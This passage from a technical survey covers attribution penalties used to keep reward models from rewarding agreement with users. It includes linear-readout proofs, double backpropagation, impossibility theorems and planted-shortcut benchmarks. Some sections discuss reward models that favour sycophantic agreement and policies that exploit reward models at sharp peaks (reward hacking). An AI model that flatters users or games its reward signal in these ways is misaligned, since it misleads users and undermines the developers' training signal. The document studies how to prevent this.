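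Stable attributions don't ensure that a model relies on the right feature. For linear models, Chen and colleagues prove that one version of their objective amounts to subtracting a multiple of $|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots$ from every margin. In the two-feature example, this sum is 2.20 for both the weights (1.10, 1.10) and the weights (2.20, 0), so their objective would have the same value for the model that relies on agreement and the one that doesn't.

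All these methods can work on inputs, but agreement with a user isn't tied to particular words. One response may express it with "you're right" and another by adopting the user's mistake without comment, and "you're right" may also open a correct answer. Chen and colleagues computed attributions for the neurons of an intermediate layer instead. Fel and colleagues later computed them for a concept direction, usually a difference of means, so the annotator only has to provide examples with and without the feature. This is much less work than marking words in every text.

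The same framework allows conditional rules. Fel and colleagues multiply the squared attribution by 1 when a chosen context is present in the activations and by 0 when it is absent:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \mathbb{1}(z_k > 0)\,\nu(z,v_k)^2\Big]$$

where $z_k$ measures context $k$ and $v_k$ is the direction that the model should ignore in that context. For a reward model, one could in principle penalise reliance on agreement only when the user is wrong, and so spare the helpful kind of agreement. That would require activations that reliably distinguish the two cases, and Fel and colleagues tried conditional rules only on image classifiers.

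### Seven measures of attribution along a direction

Fel and colleagues list seven measures that can serve as $\nu$. Let $s$ be the readout's output, $a = \langle z,v\rangle$ the activation's coordinate along $v$, and $z_{\setminus v} = z - a v$ the activation with that coordinate set to zero. In the table, the feature is agreement and $s$ is a reward score.

The last column applies each measure to a score that rises by one point for each unit of the agreement coordinate until the coordinate reaches 1, then stays flat. The response has a coordinate of 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

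| Measure | Attribution $\nu(z,v)$ | Question about the score | Value when the score has levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $\langle \nabla s(z), v\rangle$ | How fast does it change if agreement increases slightly? | 0 |
| Gradient × Input | $a\,\langle \nabla s(z), v\rangle$ | How much does agreement contribute, if the slope here holds all the way to zero? | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | $a\int_0^1 \langle \nabla s(z_{\setminus v} + \alpha a v), v\rangle\, d\alpha$ | How much does agreement contribute, adding up the actual slopes on the way from zero? | 1 |
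| SmoothGrad | $\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\langle \nabla s(z+\epsilon), v\rangle$, with $\epsilon$ random in all directions | How fast does it change on average around this response? | 0.16 |
| Noise | $s(z + \xi v) - s(z)$, with $\xi$ a random number | How much does it change if agreement shifts at random? | 0 for most draws; 0.27 as a root mean square |
| Shuffle | $s(z_{\setminus v} + \tilde{a} v) - s(z)$, with $\tilde{a}$ from another response | How much does it change if the response has another response's agreement? | −1 if $\tilde{a}=0$; 0 if $\tilde{a}=3$ |
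| Deletion | $s(z) - s(z_{\setminus v})$ | How much does it change if agreement goes to zero? | 1 |

The same questions apply when $s$ is a preference margin instead of a score. Fel and colleagues prove that penalties based on these measures differ only by a constant factor when the readout is linear.

In the levelled-off case, Gradient and Gradient × Input are zero even though agreement adds a full point to the response's score. A penalty based on either would therefore have no effect on this response. The penalty could still affect training through responses with coordinates below 1, where the slope is 1, so this weakness is serious only if most training responses lie on the flat part.

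Integrated Gradients and Deletion have the same value in the table because adding up the slopes along a straight line gives the difference between the values at its two ends. Along a single direction, the two methods therefore always agree, apart from the error of approximating the integral. They differ only when a change in the output is divided among several features.

Both need care when zero is the reference point. If agreeable responses have coordinates around 7 and other responses around 5, setting the coordinate to zero creates an activation unlike any the model normally produces. Fel and colleagues' proof assumes activations centred on their mean, so that zero is the average. Erion and colleagues describe a similar problem with images, where a black reference image makes black pixels seem unimportant. They avoid this by averaging over reference images from the training data. Shuffle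 is the closest counterpart along a direction, since it uses only coordinates that occur in real responses, but combining one response's agreement coordinate with the rest of another response's activation may still be unnatural.

SmoothGrad averages the slopes before the penalty squares them, while Noise and Shuffle square each change in score before averaging. If the score rises with agreement on one side of a response's agreement level and falls equally fast on the other, the slopes can cancel in SmoothGrad. Noise would still detect the dependence, because squared changes are never negative and so can't cancel.

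The measures also respond differently to the scale of the activations. Suppose all activations double and the readout's weights halve, so every score stays the same. The Gradient attribution halves and its penalty falls to a quarter, although the model relies on the feature as much as before. Gradient × Input doesn't change, because the coordinate doubles as the slope halves. A $\lambda$ that suits one measure or layer may therefore be far too large or too small for another.

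### Why gradient penalties need a second backward pass

Ordinary training uses a forward pass, which computes the loss, and a backward pass, which works back through the same operations to find how the loss changes with each weight. A penalty on a gradient adds a derivative to the loss, so the software also has to differentiate that derivative with respect to the weights. Drucker and LeCun called this procedure double backpropagation.

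Consider a readout with a ReLU, a common operation that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

$$s = 3\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{quality} + 0.5\cdot\text{agreement})$$

Let quality and agreement both be 1, and let $\lambda$ be 0.1. One training step goes as follows.

1. The forward pass computes the score, which is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5.
2. A backward pass from the score to the activations finds the slope along agreement. The ReLU's input is positive, so the slope is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The software records this multiplication as if it were part of the forward pass.
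3. The penalty is 0.1 × 1.5² = 0.225. The software adds it to the task loss.
4. A second backward pass runs from the total loss to the weights. It goes back through the forward pass and also through the recorded multiplication.

The penalty's gradient is 0.9 with respect to the inner weight of 0.5 and 0.15 with respect to the outer weight of 3. The penalty therefore acts mainly on the inner weight, which connects agreement to the score, and doesn't directly affect the weight on quality inside the ReLU. If the software did not record the multiplication in step 2, it would treat the slope of 1.5 as a fixed number. The penalty would then add 0.225 to the loss without changing any weights.

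Double backpropagation never builds the full matrix of the score's second derivatives, which is enormous in a large network, because it needs only the derivative of one number per example, the slope along $v$. Fel and colleagues show that in a readout made of ReLU layers, the penalty's update to each layer looks like an ordinary training update, except that the direction $v$ replaces the activation in the forward pass. The update is proportional to the current attribution, so it shrinks as the attribution approaches zero.

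The two penalties can change different parts of the model. In a ReLU readout, the slope stays constant under small changes to the activation, so the Gradient penalty provides no training signal to the layers below $z$, which compute the activation. Gradient × Input does provide a signal to those layers because it includes the coordinate $a$, and the model can reduce the penalty by shrinking $a$ as well as the slope. A developer who wants only the readout to change can treat $a$ as a constant when differentiating the penalty.

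The penalty takes extra memory to store the record of the first backward pass and extra compute to differentiate through it. The first backward pass stops at $z$, so this extra work is limited to the readout. A penalty at a late layer therefore takes less memory and compute than one at an early layer or at the input.

Forward-mode differentiation avoids the second backward pass. It carries two numbers through the readout for every activation, its value and its rate of change along $v$. The slope is available at the end of the forward pass, and one ordinary backward pass completes the step. Noise, Shuffle and Deletion need no second derivatives, because the software runs the readout on the original and the changed activation and subtracts the results.

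Integrated Gradients needs much more computation when there are many inputs, because comparing the two ends of the path no longer gives each input's share. Erion and colleagues note that the method's inventors recommend 20 to 300 gradient calculations per example, and that an earlier group found training took up to 30 times as long as usual. Their method, expected gradients, chooses one random reference and one random point on the path for each example at every training step, which adds only one gradient calculation per step. Each estimate is noisy, but the errors average out over many steps.

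### Penalising a preference margin

An explicit reward model scores the two responses in a pair separately. The slope of the margin along the preferred response's activations is therefore the slope of that response's score, and the slope along the rejected response's activations is minus the slope of its score. Squaring removes the sign, so a Gradient penalty on the margin is equivalent to a penalty on the two scores. But the software has to change one response at a time. In the two-feature example, raising agreement by 1 in both responses adds $w_2$ to both scores and leaves the margin unchanged, so a model that relies on agreement would appear not to.

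Under DPO, the reference model's probabilities don't depend on the policy's activations, so they don't contribute to the margin's gradient with respect to those activations. Computing the penalty requires double backpropagation only through the policy's upper layers.

A language model has a separate activation for every token, so the developer must also choose where in the text to measure attribution. In one DPO run with a 7-billion-parameter model, Fel and colleagues used Gradient × Input on the activations after block 17 of 32, with $\lambda = 0.3$. They computed the penalty over the first 1,024 tokens of both the preferred and the rejected sequence, averaging the top 10% of response tokens in each. Averaging over all tokens could dilute an effect that occurs in only a few words, such as those where a response gives in to the user.

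The concept direction can also change as the model learns, and a penalty along the old direction would then miss part of the feature. In this run, Fel and colleagues recomputed the direction every 10 training steps from a fixed set of conversations and averaged it with the previous one. The penalty therefore needs labelled examples throughout training, in addition to the preference pairs.

### Gradients with respect to the policy's parameters

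Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also penalise a gradient, but for a different purpose. They leave the reward model as it is and change how reinforcement learning trains the policy against it:

$$\max_{\phi}\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_{\phi} J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the policy's parameters, $J(\phi)$ is the average reward of its responses, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty depends on how the average reward changes with the policy's parameters, whereas an attribution penalty depends on how the score changes with a feature of the response.

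A reward model can rely on an unwanted feature even when the loss has a small gradient with respect to the model's parameters. When ordinary training of the two-feature reward model ends at weights of (1.10, 1.10), the loss has a gradient of zero with respect to both weights, but the reward's gradient with respect to agreement is still 1.10.

Ackermann and colleagues argue that policies often exploit a reward model at sharp peaks, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. Penalising the gradient steers training towards flatter regions, where they expect the reward model to be more accurate. They too avoid second derivatives, by computing the gradient at the current parameters and again after a small step along it, then dividing the difference by the step size.

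This method doesn't require anyone to name an unwanted feature, which helps when nobody knows what the policy will exploit. For the same reason, it can't distinguish agreement from quality. Ackermann and colleagues' theory also assumes that responses vary continuously, which text doesn't. They don't show that the method avoids regions where the reward is flat but wrong, which could arise if a reward model gave every agreeable response the same undeserved bonus.

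## What the mathematics guarantees about the penalty and about attribution

The seven measures of attribution give different results when a score has levelled off. On a linear readout, they differ only by a constant factor, and Fel and colleagues prove that penalizing any of them then selects a model that fits the task as well as possible and ignores the unwanted feature. The proof needs assumptions that most reward models don't meet. A nonlinear model can rely strongly on a feature whose attribution is zero, and several theorems show that this problem isn't limited to a single attribution method.

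### Linear readouts

A linear readout computes the score as $s(z) = w\cdot z + b$, with a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$. Its slope along the concept direction $v$ is $w\cdot v$ everywhere. Each attribution is therefore $w\cdot v$ times a factor that doesn't depend on the weights, and its average square is $c\,(w\cdot v)^2$:

| Measure | Attribution | Constant $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | $w\cdot v$ | 1 |
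| Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, Deletion | $a\,(w\cdot v)$ | $\mathbb{E}[a^2]$ |
| Noise | $\xi\,(w\cdot v)$ | $\sigma^2$ |
| Shuffle | $(\tilde a - a)\,(w\cdot v)$ | $2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$ |

Here $a$ is the activation's coordinate along $v$, with an average of zero, and $\tilde a$ is the coordinate of an independently chosen response. The noise $\xi$ has variance $\sigma^2$. All the constants are positive if the coordinate varies between responses and the noise isn't zero. The penalty is then zero exactly when $w\cdot v = 0$, which means moving an activation along $v$ leaves the score unchanged.

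Now suppose that at least one minimiser of the task loss $\mathcal{R}$ also satisfies $w\cdot v = 0$. Proposition 5 of Fel and colleagues states that, for every $\lambda > 0$,

$$\arg\min_{w,b}\big(\mathcal{R} + \lambda c\,(w\cdot v)^2\big) \;=\; \arg\min_{w,b}\mathcal{R}\;\cap\;\{w\cdot v = 0\}$$

At the minimiser that ignores $v$, the penalty is zero, so the sum of the task loss and the penalty equals the lowest possible task loss. The sum can't go lower, because the penalty is never negative. Any other minimiser of the sum must therefore also have the lowest task loss and a penalty of zero.

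Even a small $\lambda$ is therefore enough if training reaches the minimum, which is why any positive $\lambda$ selects (2.20, 0) in the two-feature reward model. The choice of measure changes only the penalty's scale. If the coordinate has a variance of 4, a Shuffle penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ equals a Gradient penalty with $\lambda = 0.8$.

A linear readout with fixed activations means that the developer trains only a new scoring layer on top of a frozen language model. Developers usually train the layers below as well, and training can then lower some of these penalties by changing the activations instead of the readout.

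The task must also have an optimal solution that doesn't use the feature. It has none when raters favour agreement for its own sake. The penalty then shrinks the weight on agreement but doesn't remove it, though all seven measures still lead to the same weights once $\lambda$ is adjusted for the constant. The proposition also doesn't apply if raters always choose the response that is higher on both features, because larger weights then always reduce the Bradley-Terry loss, so it has no minimum. In the two-feature model, gradient descent still shrinks the weight on agreement towards zero while the weight on quality keeps growing.

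The same algebra shows which changes to the activations can replace a penalty. With half the squared error as the loss, adding zero-mean random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ along $v$ during training is equivalent, on average, to penalising $(w\cdot v)^2$ with weight $\sigma^2/2$. Adding the same constant shift to every activation has no such effect because $b$ can absorb it, and in a preference margin the shift cancels even without $b$. Deleting the coordinate along $v$ during training doesn't work by itself either, because the weight along $v$ receives no gradient, keeps its starting value and affects the score again when the coordinate is restored.

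### Penalising the gradient of the loss

The linear case also gives an exact form to the objection against penalising the gradient of the loss instead of the score. If the loss is $\tfrac12(s-y)^2$ for a target $y$, its slope along $v$ is $(s-y)(w\cdot v)$. The average square is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-y)^2\big]\,(w\cdot v)^2 = 2\,\mathcal{R}(w)\,(w\cdot v)^2$$

Fel and colleagues write this without the factor of 2, which doesn't affect their argument. Because $\mathcal{R}$ is zero at every exact fit, an exact fit that uses only the unwanted feature gets the same penalty as one that ignores it.

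The objection is weaker when raters disagree. In the two-feature model, the predicted probability is 0.9 and the raters make the other choice in 10% of pairs. The average squared difference between label and prediction is $0.9\times0.1^2 + 0.1\times0.9^2 = 0.09$. A loss-gradient penalty would therefore equal $0.09\,w_2^2$ at the best fit, which is small but still enough to favour (2.20, 0) over the alternatives. A large network that memorises the training labels, including the mistaken ones, would remove even this small penalty.

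Fel and colleagues' objection to Ross and colleagues doesn't apply to the original formula. The penalty in that formula contains no label, and it vanishes when the model is undecided rather than when it is confident. Ross and colleagues report that penalising log-probabilities worked best in practice, and they observe that the gradients of log-probabilities are more consistent within a decision region than the gradients of probabilities.

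### The direction that detects a feature and the direction in which it moves activations

Proposition 5 holds for any fixed $v$, including a wrong one, such as the direction of a probe. Fel and colleagues use a distinction from neuroimaging between the filter, which is the direction that best detects a feature, and the pattern, which is the direction along which the feature moves the activations. If a feature moves activations along $v$ and varies independently of everything else, the best linear detector points along $\Sigma^{-1}v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The filter and the pattern are then the same direction if the activations vary equally in all directions.

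Take activations with two coordinates. The second is politeness, which has a variance of 1. The first is 0.8 times politeness plus 0.6 times agreement, where agreement is +1 or −1 equally often and independent of politeness. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad v = (1,0),\qquad \Sigma^{-1}v \propto (1,-0.8)$$

Agreement changes only the first coordinate, but that coordinate alone is a poor detector of agreement because politeness changes it too. The filter subtracts 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first, which removes politeness and leaves 0.6 times agreement, so it detects agreement perfectly.

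The filter fails as a direction to penalise. The weights $w = (0.8, 1)$ incur no penalty along it, because $0.8\times1 - 1\times0.8 = 0$, yet their component along $v$ is 0.8. When a response changes from disagreeing to agreeing, its first coordinate rises by 1.2 and its score by 0.96. A penalty along $v$ would drive the first weight to zero and leave a score that depends only on politeness.

Fel and colleagues describe the difference between the two directions as a trade-off between how well a direction predicts the feature and how much the activations vary along it. They prove that the difference of means maximises the squared correlation with the feature times the variance. In the example, this product is $0.36\times1 = 0.36$ for the pattern and about $1\times0.22 = 0.22$ for the filter. A direction with little variance is a poor target for a penalty, because the readout can get most of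 its information about the feature from other directions. Raising the variance in the product to a power $\gamma$ gives a family of directions, from the best detector at $\gamma = 0$, through the difference of means at $\gamma = 1$, towards the direction of greatest overall variance as $\gamma$ grows.

The difference of means gives the wrong direction when the two sets of examples also differ in something else. Suppose that 80% of the agreeing examples are correct but only 20% of the disagreeing ones are. In the two-feature model, with both features equal to 0 or 1, the difference of means is then (0.6, 1) instead of (0, 1). The proposition still applies, but the weights must now satisfy both $w_1 + w_2 = 2.20$ and $0.6\,w_1 + w_2 = 0$, which gives about (5.49, −3.30). The model fits the preference pairs as well as before, but it now scores agreement negatively. If two responses are equally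 good, the agreeing one has only a 4% chance of being preferred. The penalty is zero even with this error, so developers need to balance the contrasting examples and then test the trained model on edited text.

### Nonlinear readouts: saturation and interactions

If a task-optimal model with zero penalty exists, minimising the penalised objective selects such a model. The proof works for any non-negative penalty and doesn't require a linear readout. With a nonlinear readout, however, zero penalty doesn't guarantee zero reliance on the unwanted features. Training may also stop at a solution that isn't the overall minimum.

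One cause is saturation, which Erion and colleagues trace to the large flat regions of operations such as ReLUs and sigmoids. The logistic function, for instance, rises from 0.5 to 0.998 as its input goes from 0 to 6, but its slope at 6 is only about 0.0025. This is a good reason to attribute the preference margin rather than the probability calculated from it, because a model could otherwise shrink the penalty almost to zero by becoming very confident.

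Saturation matters most for features that are either present or absent. If the agreement coordinate is near 0 in some responses and near 2 in the others, a readout can be flat near both values and rise by a point in between. The Gradient penalty is then zero for every training response, even though agreement raises the readout by a point.

A limit on curvature would rule this out. If the slope along $v$ is zero at one point and changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, the score can change by at most $Md^2/2$ over a distance $d$ from that point. With $M = 0.1$ and $d = 2$, the limit is 0.2 points. ReLU networks have no such limit on curvature, because their slope jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off.

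Measures that compare the score at two points give a stronger guarantee. If the expected Noise penalty is exactly zero for a response and the readout is continuous, the score must be constant along the whole line through that response in direction $v$, because normally distributed noise can reach every part of the line. In practice, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 would almost never move a response from coordinate 0 to coordinate 2, so a sampled penalty could stay near zero even if the scores at those coordinates differed. Shuffle often compares such coordinates because it takes its replacement from another response.

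These measures can also miss a model's reliance on a feature when features interact. For example, suppose a model represents agreement in two directions, one for phrases such as "you're right" and one for adopting the user's claim, with coordinates $a_1$ and $a_2$. Suppose also that the score is the smaller of 1 and $a_1 + a_2$, and that both coordinates are 1. Deleting only one coordinate leaves the score at 1, but deleting both reduces it to 0. Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Deletion are zero along either direction alone, and so is Shuffle if the replacement coordinates lie between 0 and 1.

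Applying Integrated Gradients to both coordinates together solves this problem. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the score rises during the first half and then stays flat, and each coordinate gets an attribution of 0.5. The attributions add up to the whole change in the score, a property called completeness. Erion and colleagues prefer complete methods because such methods can't miss a contribution when the score has levelled off. Fel and colleagues mention another option, which is to extend the penalty from one direction to a subspace of several directions.

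### Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

But completeness has a drawback. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves its central result for attribution methods that are both complete and linear. The model itself need not be linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

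Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who sees the attribution for one example and must decide between two accounts of how the model behaves near it, for instance that changing a feature has no effect or that it changes the output by at least some amount. Specificity is the probability that the user correctly accepts the first account, and sensitivity the probability that the user correctly rejects it. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the respective account. The theorem says that for every complete and linear method and every way of reading the attribution,

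$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin already achieves a sum of 1.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously over an interval wider than the neighbourhood around the example, and the baseline (the reference data with which the method compares the example) must include values in the outer part of that interval. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour of interest near the example with simple piecewise linear behaviour farther away. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but a class that contains only linear models doesn't. Most attribution methods correctly recover the behaviour of linear models.

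The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the example and any chosen attribution value. If the output depends on a single feature, completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal the output at the example minus the average output over the baseline. One can therefore keep the model the same near the example and change it elsewhere until that average gives the chosen attribution.

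Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as the agreement coordinate goes from 0 to 1, then falls at the same rate. For a response with a coordinate of 2 and a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives agreement an attribution of 0 because the score is the same at both ends, even though raising the coordinate by 0.1 would lower the score by 0.1. It would also give 0 if the score ignored agreement completely. A Deletion penalty is zero for this response too.

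The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Bilodeau and colleagues allow Integrated Gradients to average over a distribution of baselines, so the result also covers the expected gradients that Erion and colleagues designed for training. It doesn't cover Gradient or SmoothGrad, which are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that, for small enough changes, the plain gradient correctly identifies whether the output responds to a feature. But how small the changes must be depends on how sharply the model's output curves, which can't be determined from the gradient alone.

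*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap by defining when an explanation tells a user something new. The user already knows the class of possible models and the prediction for one example. An explanation is informative if it leaves a less complex set of possible models, where complexity means how well the models in the set can fit random labels. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative when their size and the model's curvature have known limits, and SHAP does when the trees are shallow. An explanation can also become informative if it is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the example.

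These results concern what we can infer from one attribution when we know little else about the model. They don't show that penalties fail, because a penalty uses attributions from thousands of examples, and gradient descent may rarely produce the kinds of functions that the proofs construct. But they do show that a low attribution doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature. This caution matters more with a penalty, because training then optimizes the model to lower the attribution.

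Some evidence suggests that the failures aren't confined to contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even for the simple functions $ax^n - x$ with a random coefficient $a$, and for suitable baselines, a complete and linear attribution at $x = 1$ has the opposite sign to the slope in more than a quarter of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and checked the attributions against the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. However, the image tests treated individual pixels as features, and a single pixel usually matters far less than a concept direction, so these results are weak evidence about penalties on concepts.

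Correlated features further limit attribution. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains an impossibility result for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, and a positive result for attributions to whole groups. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can reflect each model, remain the same after retraining and put every feature in order. The two-feature reward model shows why, since the weights (2.20, 0) and (0, 2.20) fit the same data but rank quality and agreement in opposite orders. This limits rankings meant to hold across retrained models, but one can still measure how much a particular model relies on agreement, and an attribution penalty needs no ranking. The preprint should also be read with some caution, because it describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that completeness and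 linearity can't coexist, although SHAP has both properties.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct test, which is to change the feature many times and record the output. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and the question is whether it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ anywhere within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ randomly chosen changes, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

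$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five changes are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten features. Testing a single concept direction this way therefore takes few evaluations, but it still requires a limit on how fast the score can change and a direction that represents the feature correctly.

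## Tests of attribution methods where the true dependence is known

The impossibility theorems show that an attribution can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens in models people train. To measure how often, researchers need a model whose true dependence they know. They can get one by altering the training data so that a model can do well only by using a feature they planted. They then check whether the attribution falls on that feature.

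*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains that common tests on unaltered data can reject a correct attribution. One such test deletes the feature with the highest attribution and records how much the prediction changes. If either of two features is enough for the prediction, deleting one changes nothing, and the test wrongly treats it as useless. Another test retrains the model without the feature. The new model may reach the same accuracy by using something else, even if the original model relied on the deleted feature.

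### Planted artefacts in bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues began with photographs of two bird species. They kept each label with probability $r$ and swapped it otherwise, so a model using only the original photographs could expect an accuracy of at most $r$ or $1-r$, whichever is larger. They then altered every image whose new label was positive, for example by adding a watermark. With $r = 0.5$, a model that scores 95% on 200 test images must be using the watermark, because a model that ignored it would have an expected accuracy of 50% and a chance of about 1 in $10^{44}$ of scoring that high.

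The correct attribution can fall outside the artefact. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a model can recognise the second class by the lack of a watermark at the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attribution to any region that either alteration could have changed.

They trained 100 image classifiers from scratch, each on a random pair of similar species and one of five alterations: blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise or a watermark. For the 70% of classifiers that exceeded 95% accuracy, nearly all the attribution should fall in the altered region, whatever its size. They tested Gradient, SmoothGrad, SHAP, GradCAM and LIME. GradCAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, and LIME hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs.

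None of the five methods consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. A map that spread attribution evenly would have scored 40%.

The results also depended on the artefact. SHAP's attribution to a watermark rose as the classifier became more accurate during training, but most other combinations of method and artefact showed a weak or noisy trend. SHAP was also better at detecting watermarks that were easier to see, although developers most need help with artefacts that they can't easily see.

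In another experiment, the original photographs stayed partly informative. SHAP approximates Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players. For a perfect classifier, this rule gives the planted feature at least $1.5 - r$ of the total, which is all of it at $r = 0.5$ and at least 70% at $r = 0.8$. As $r$ rose, SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as expected, but its attribution to the other artefacts did not.

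### Planted articles in beer reviews

For text, Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to 12,000 beer reviews. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. They trained a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions, with an attention layer that gives each word a weight. The model reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Over eleven training runs, the articles' share of attention averaged 10.3%.

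A second experiment added decoys. Only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were decoys, all changed to the same randomly chosen article. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, while the decoys received about 12.6%. When the informative articles were in the first half, one model attended almost exclusively to them, but it no longer did so after retraining.

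This shows that one can't read these attention weights as the importance of individual words. The weights may still have pointed to the right activations, because an LSTM mixes information between words before the attention layer, and the activation at a neighbouring word may contain information about an article. A penalty at a middle layer of a language model has a similar problem, because the activations that carry information about a flattering phrase may be at later tokens.

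Rationale models, which select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, did much better. Most found the articles almost perfectly in the first experiment. With decoys, however, the version trained by reinforcement learning missed some informative articles and selected uninformative ones. A person reading its selection would wrongly conclude that the decoys mattered.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) also planted words as shortcuts in text classifiers and compared many configurations of four popular attribution methods. Some configurations that earlier work had dismissed found the shortcuts better than those it had recommended, so a method's reputation is a poor guide to how well it will work. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first do a dry run, training models that must use a known feature and checking that their chosen attribution method finds it.

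### Randomising the weights or the labels

An earlier kind of test doesn't require knowing which features a model uses. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that the explanation of a trained model should differ from that of a model that has learned nothing. Their first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards. Their second trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. In both tests, they compared the resulting attribution maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

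Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values when backpropagating through each ReLU, gave almost the same maps with random weights as with trained ones. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input had mixed results. The correlation between the original and new attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions, the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, and the input can dominate the product. A squared penalty also ignores signs, so a Gradient × Input penalty may partly reflect how strongly a response has the feature rather than how strongly the score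 depends on it.

The randomisation tests matter for training as well as for explanation. A penalty acts by changing the weights, so penalising an attribution that hardly varies with the weights would have little effect. The plain gradient passes these tests, but Guided Backpropagation fails them and would therefore be a poor basis for a penalty.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed the verdict on Guided Backpropagation and argued that the results depend on the data. Its tests used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network. The original tests may therefore have been hard to pass partly because each image had one prominent object, which many kinds of map would highlight.

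### Looking for a shortcut that nobody has named

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of images, using hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To establish the true dependence, they added the artefact to images that a model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as relying on the artefact if more than 85% of these images moved to the artefact's class. To count as normal, a model had to stay below 10% for every artefact and class.

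They then compared each attribution map for a tagged image with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The table gives the similarity on an index where 1 means identical. They regard 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Bone age, model relies on tag | Bone age, normal model | Dog breeds, model relies on tag | Dog breeds, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
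| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps highlighted the tag about as clearly whether or not the model relied on it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of reliance. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on blur.

The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is along a concept direction and so comes closest to an attribution penalty. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when they tested for those concepts, and it was less prone to false alarms than the maps. It performed poorly on blur, even when they tested for it. When they tested only unrelated concepts, its scores did not reveal that the model relied on a shortcut.

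Two hundred people rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants who were not warned about shortcuts did not clearly reject a model that relied on one, whichever type of explanation they saw. Their median rating was 3 with explanations and 4 without. Among participants who were warned, only the TCAV group rejected the model, with a median rating of 2. Training with an attribution penalty is closer to the case with a warning, because developers name the unwanted feature before training.

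In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected that the similarity index is hard to interpret. In their trial with artificial maps, pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map, almost as high as the 1 a perfect map scores. They proposed training a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model relies on a shortcut. For each of three artefacts, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't, and held out 30 of each for testing.

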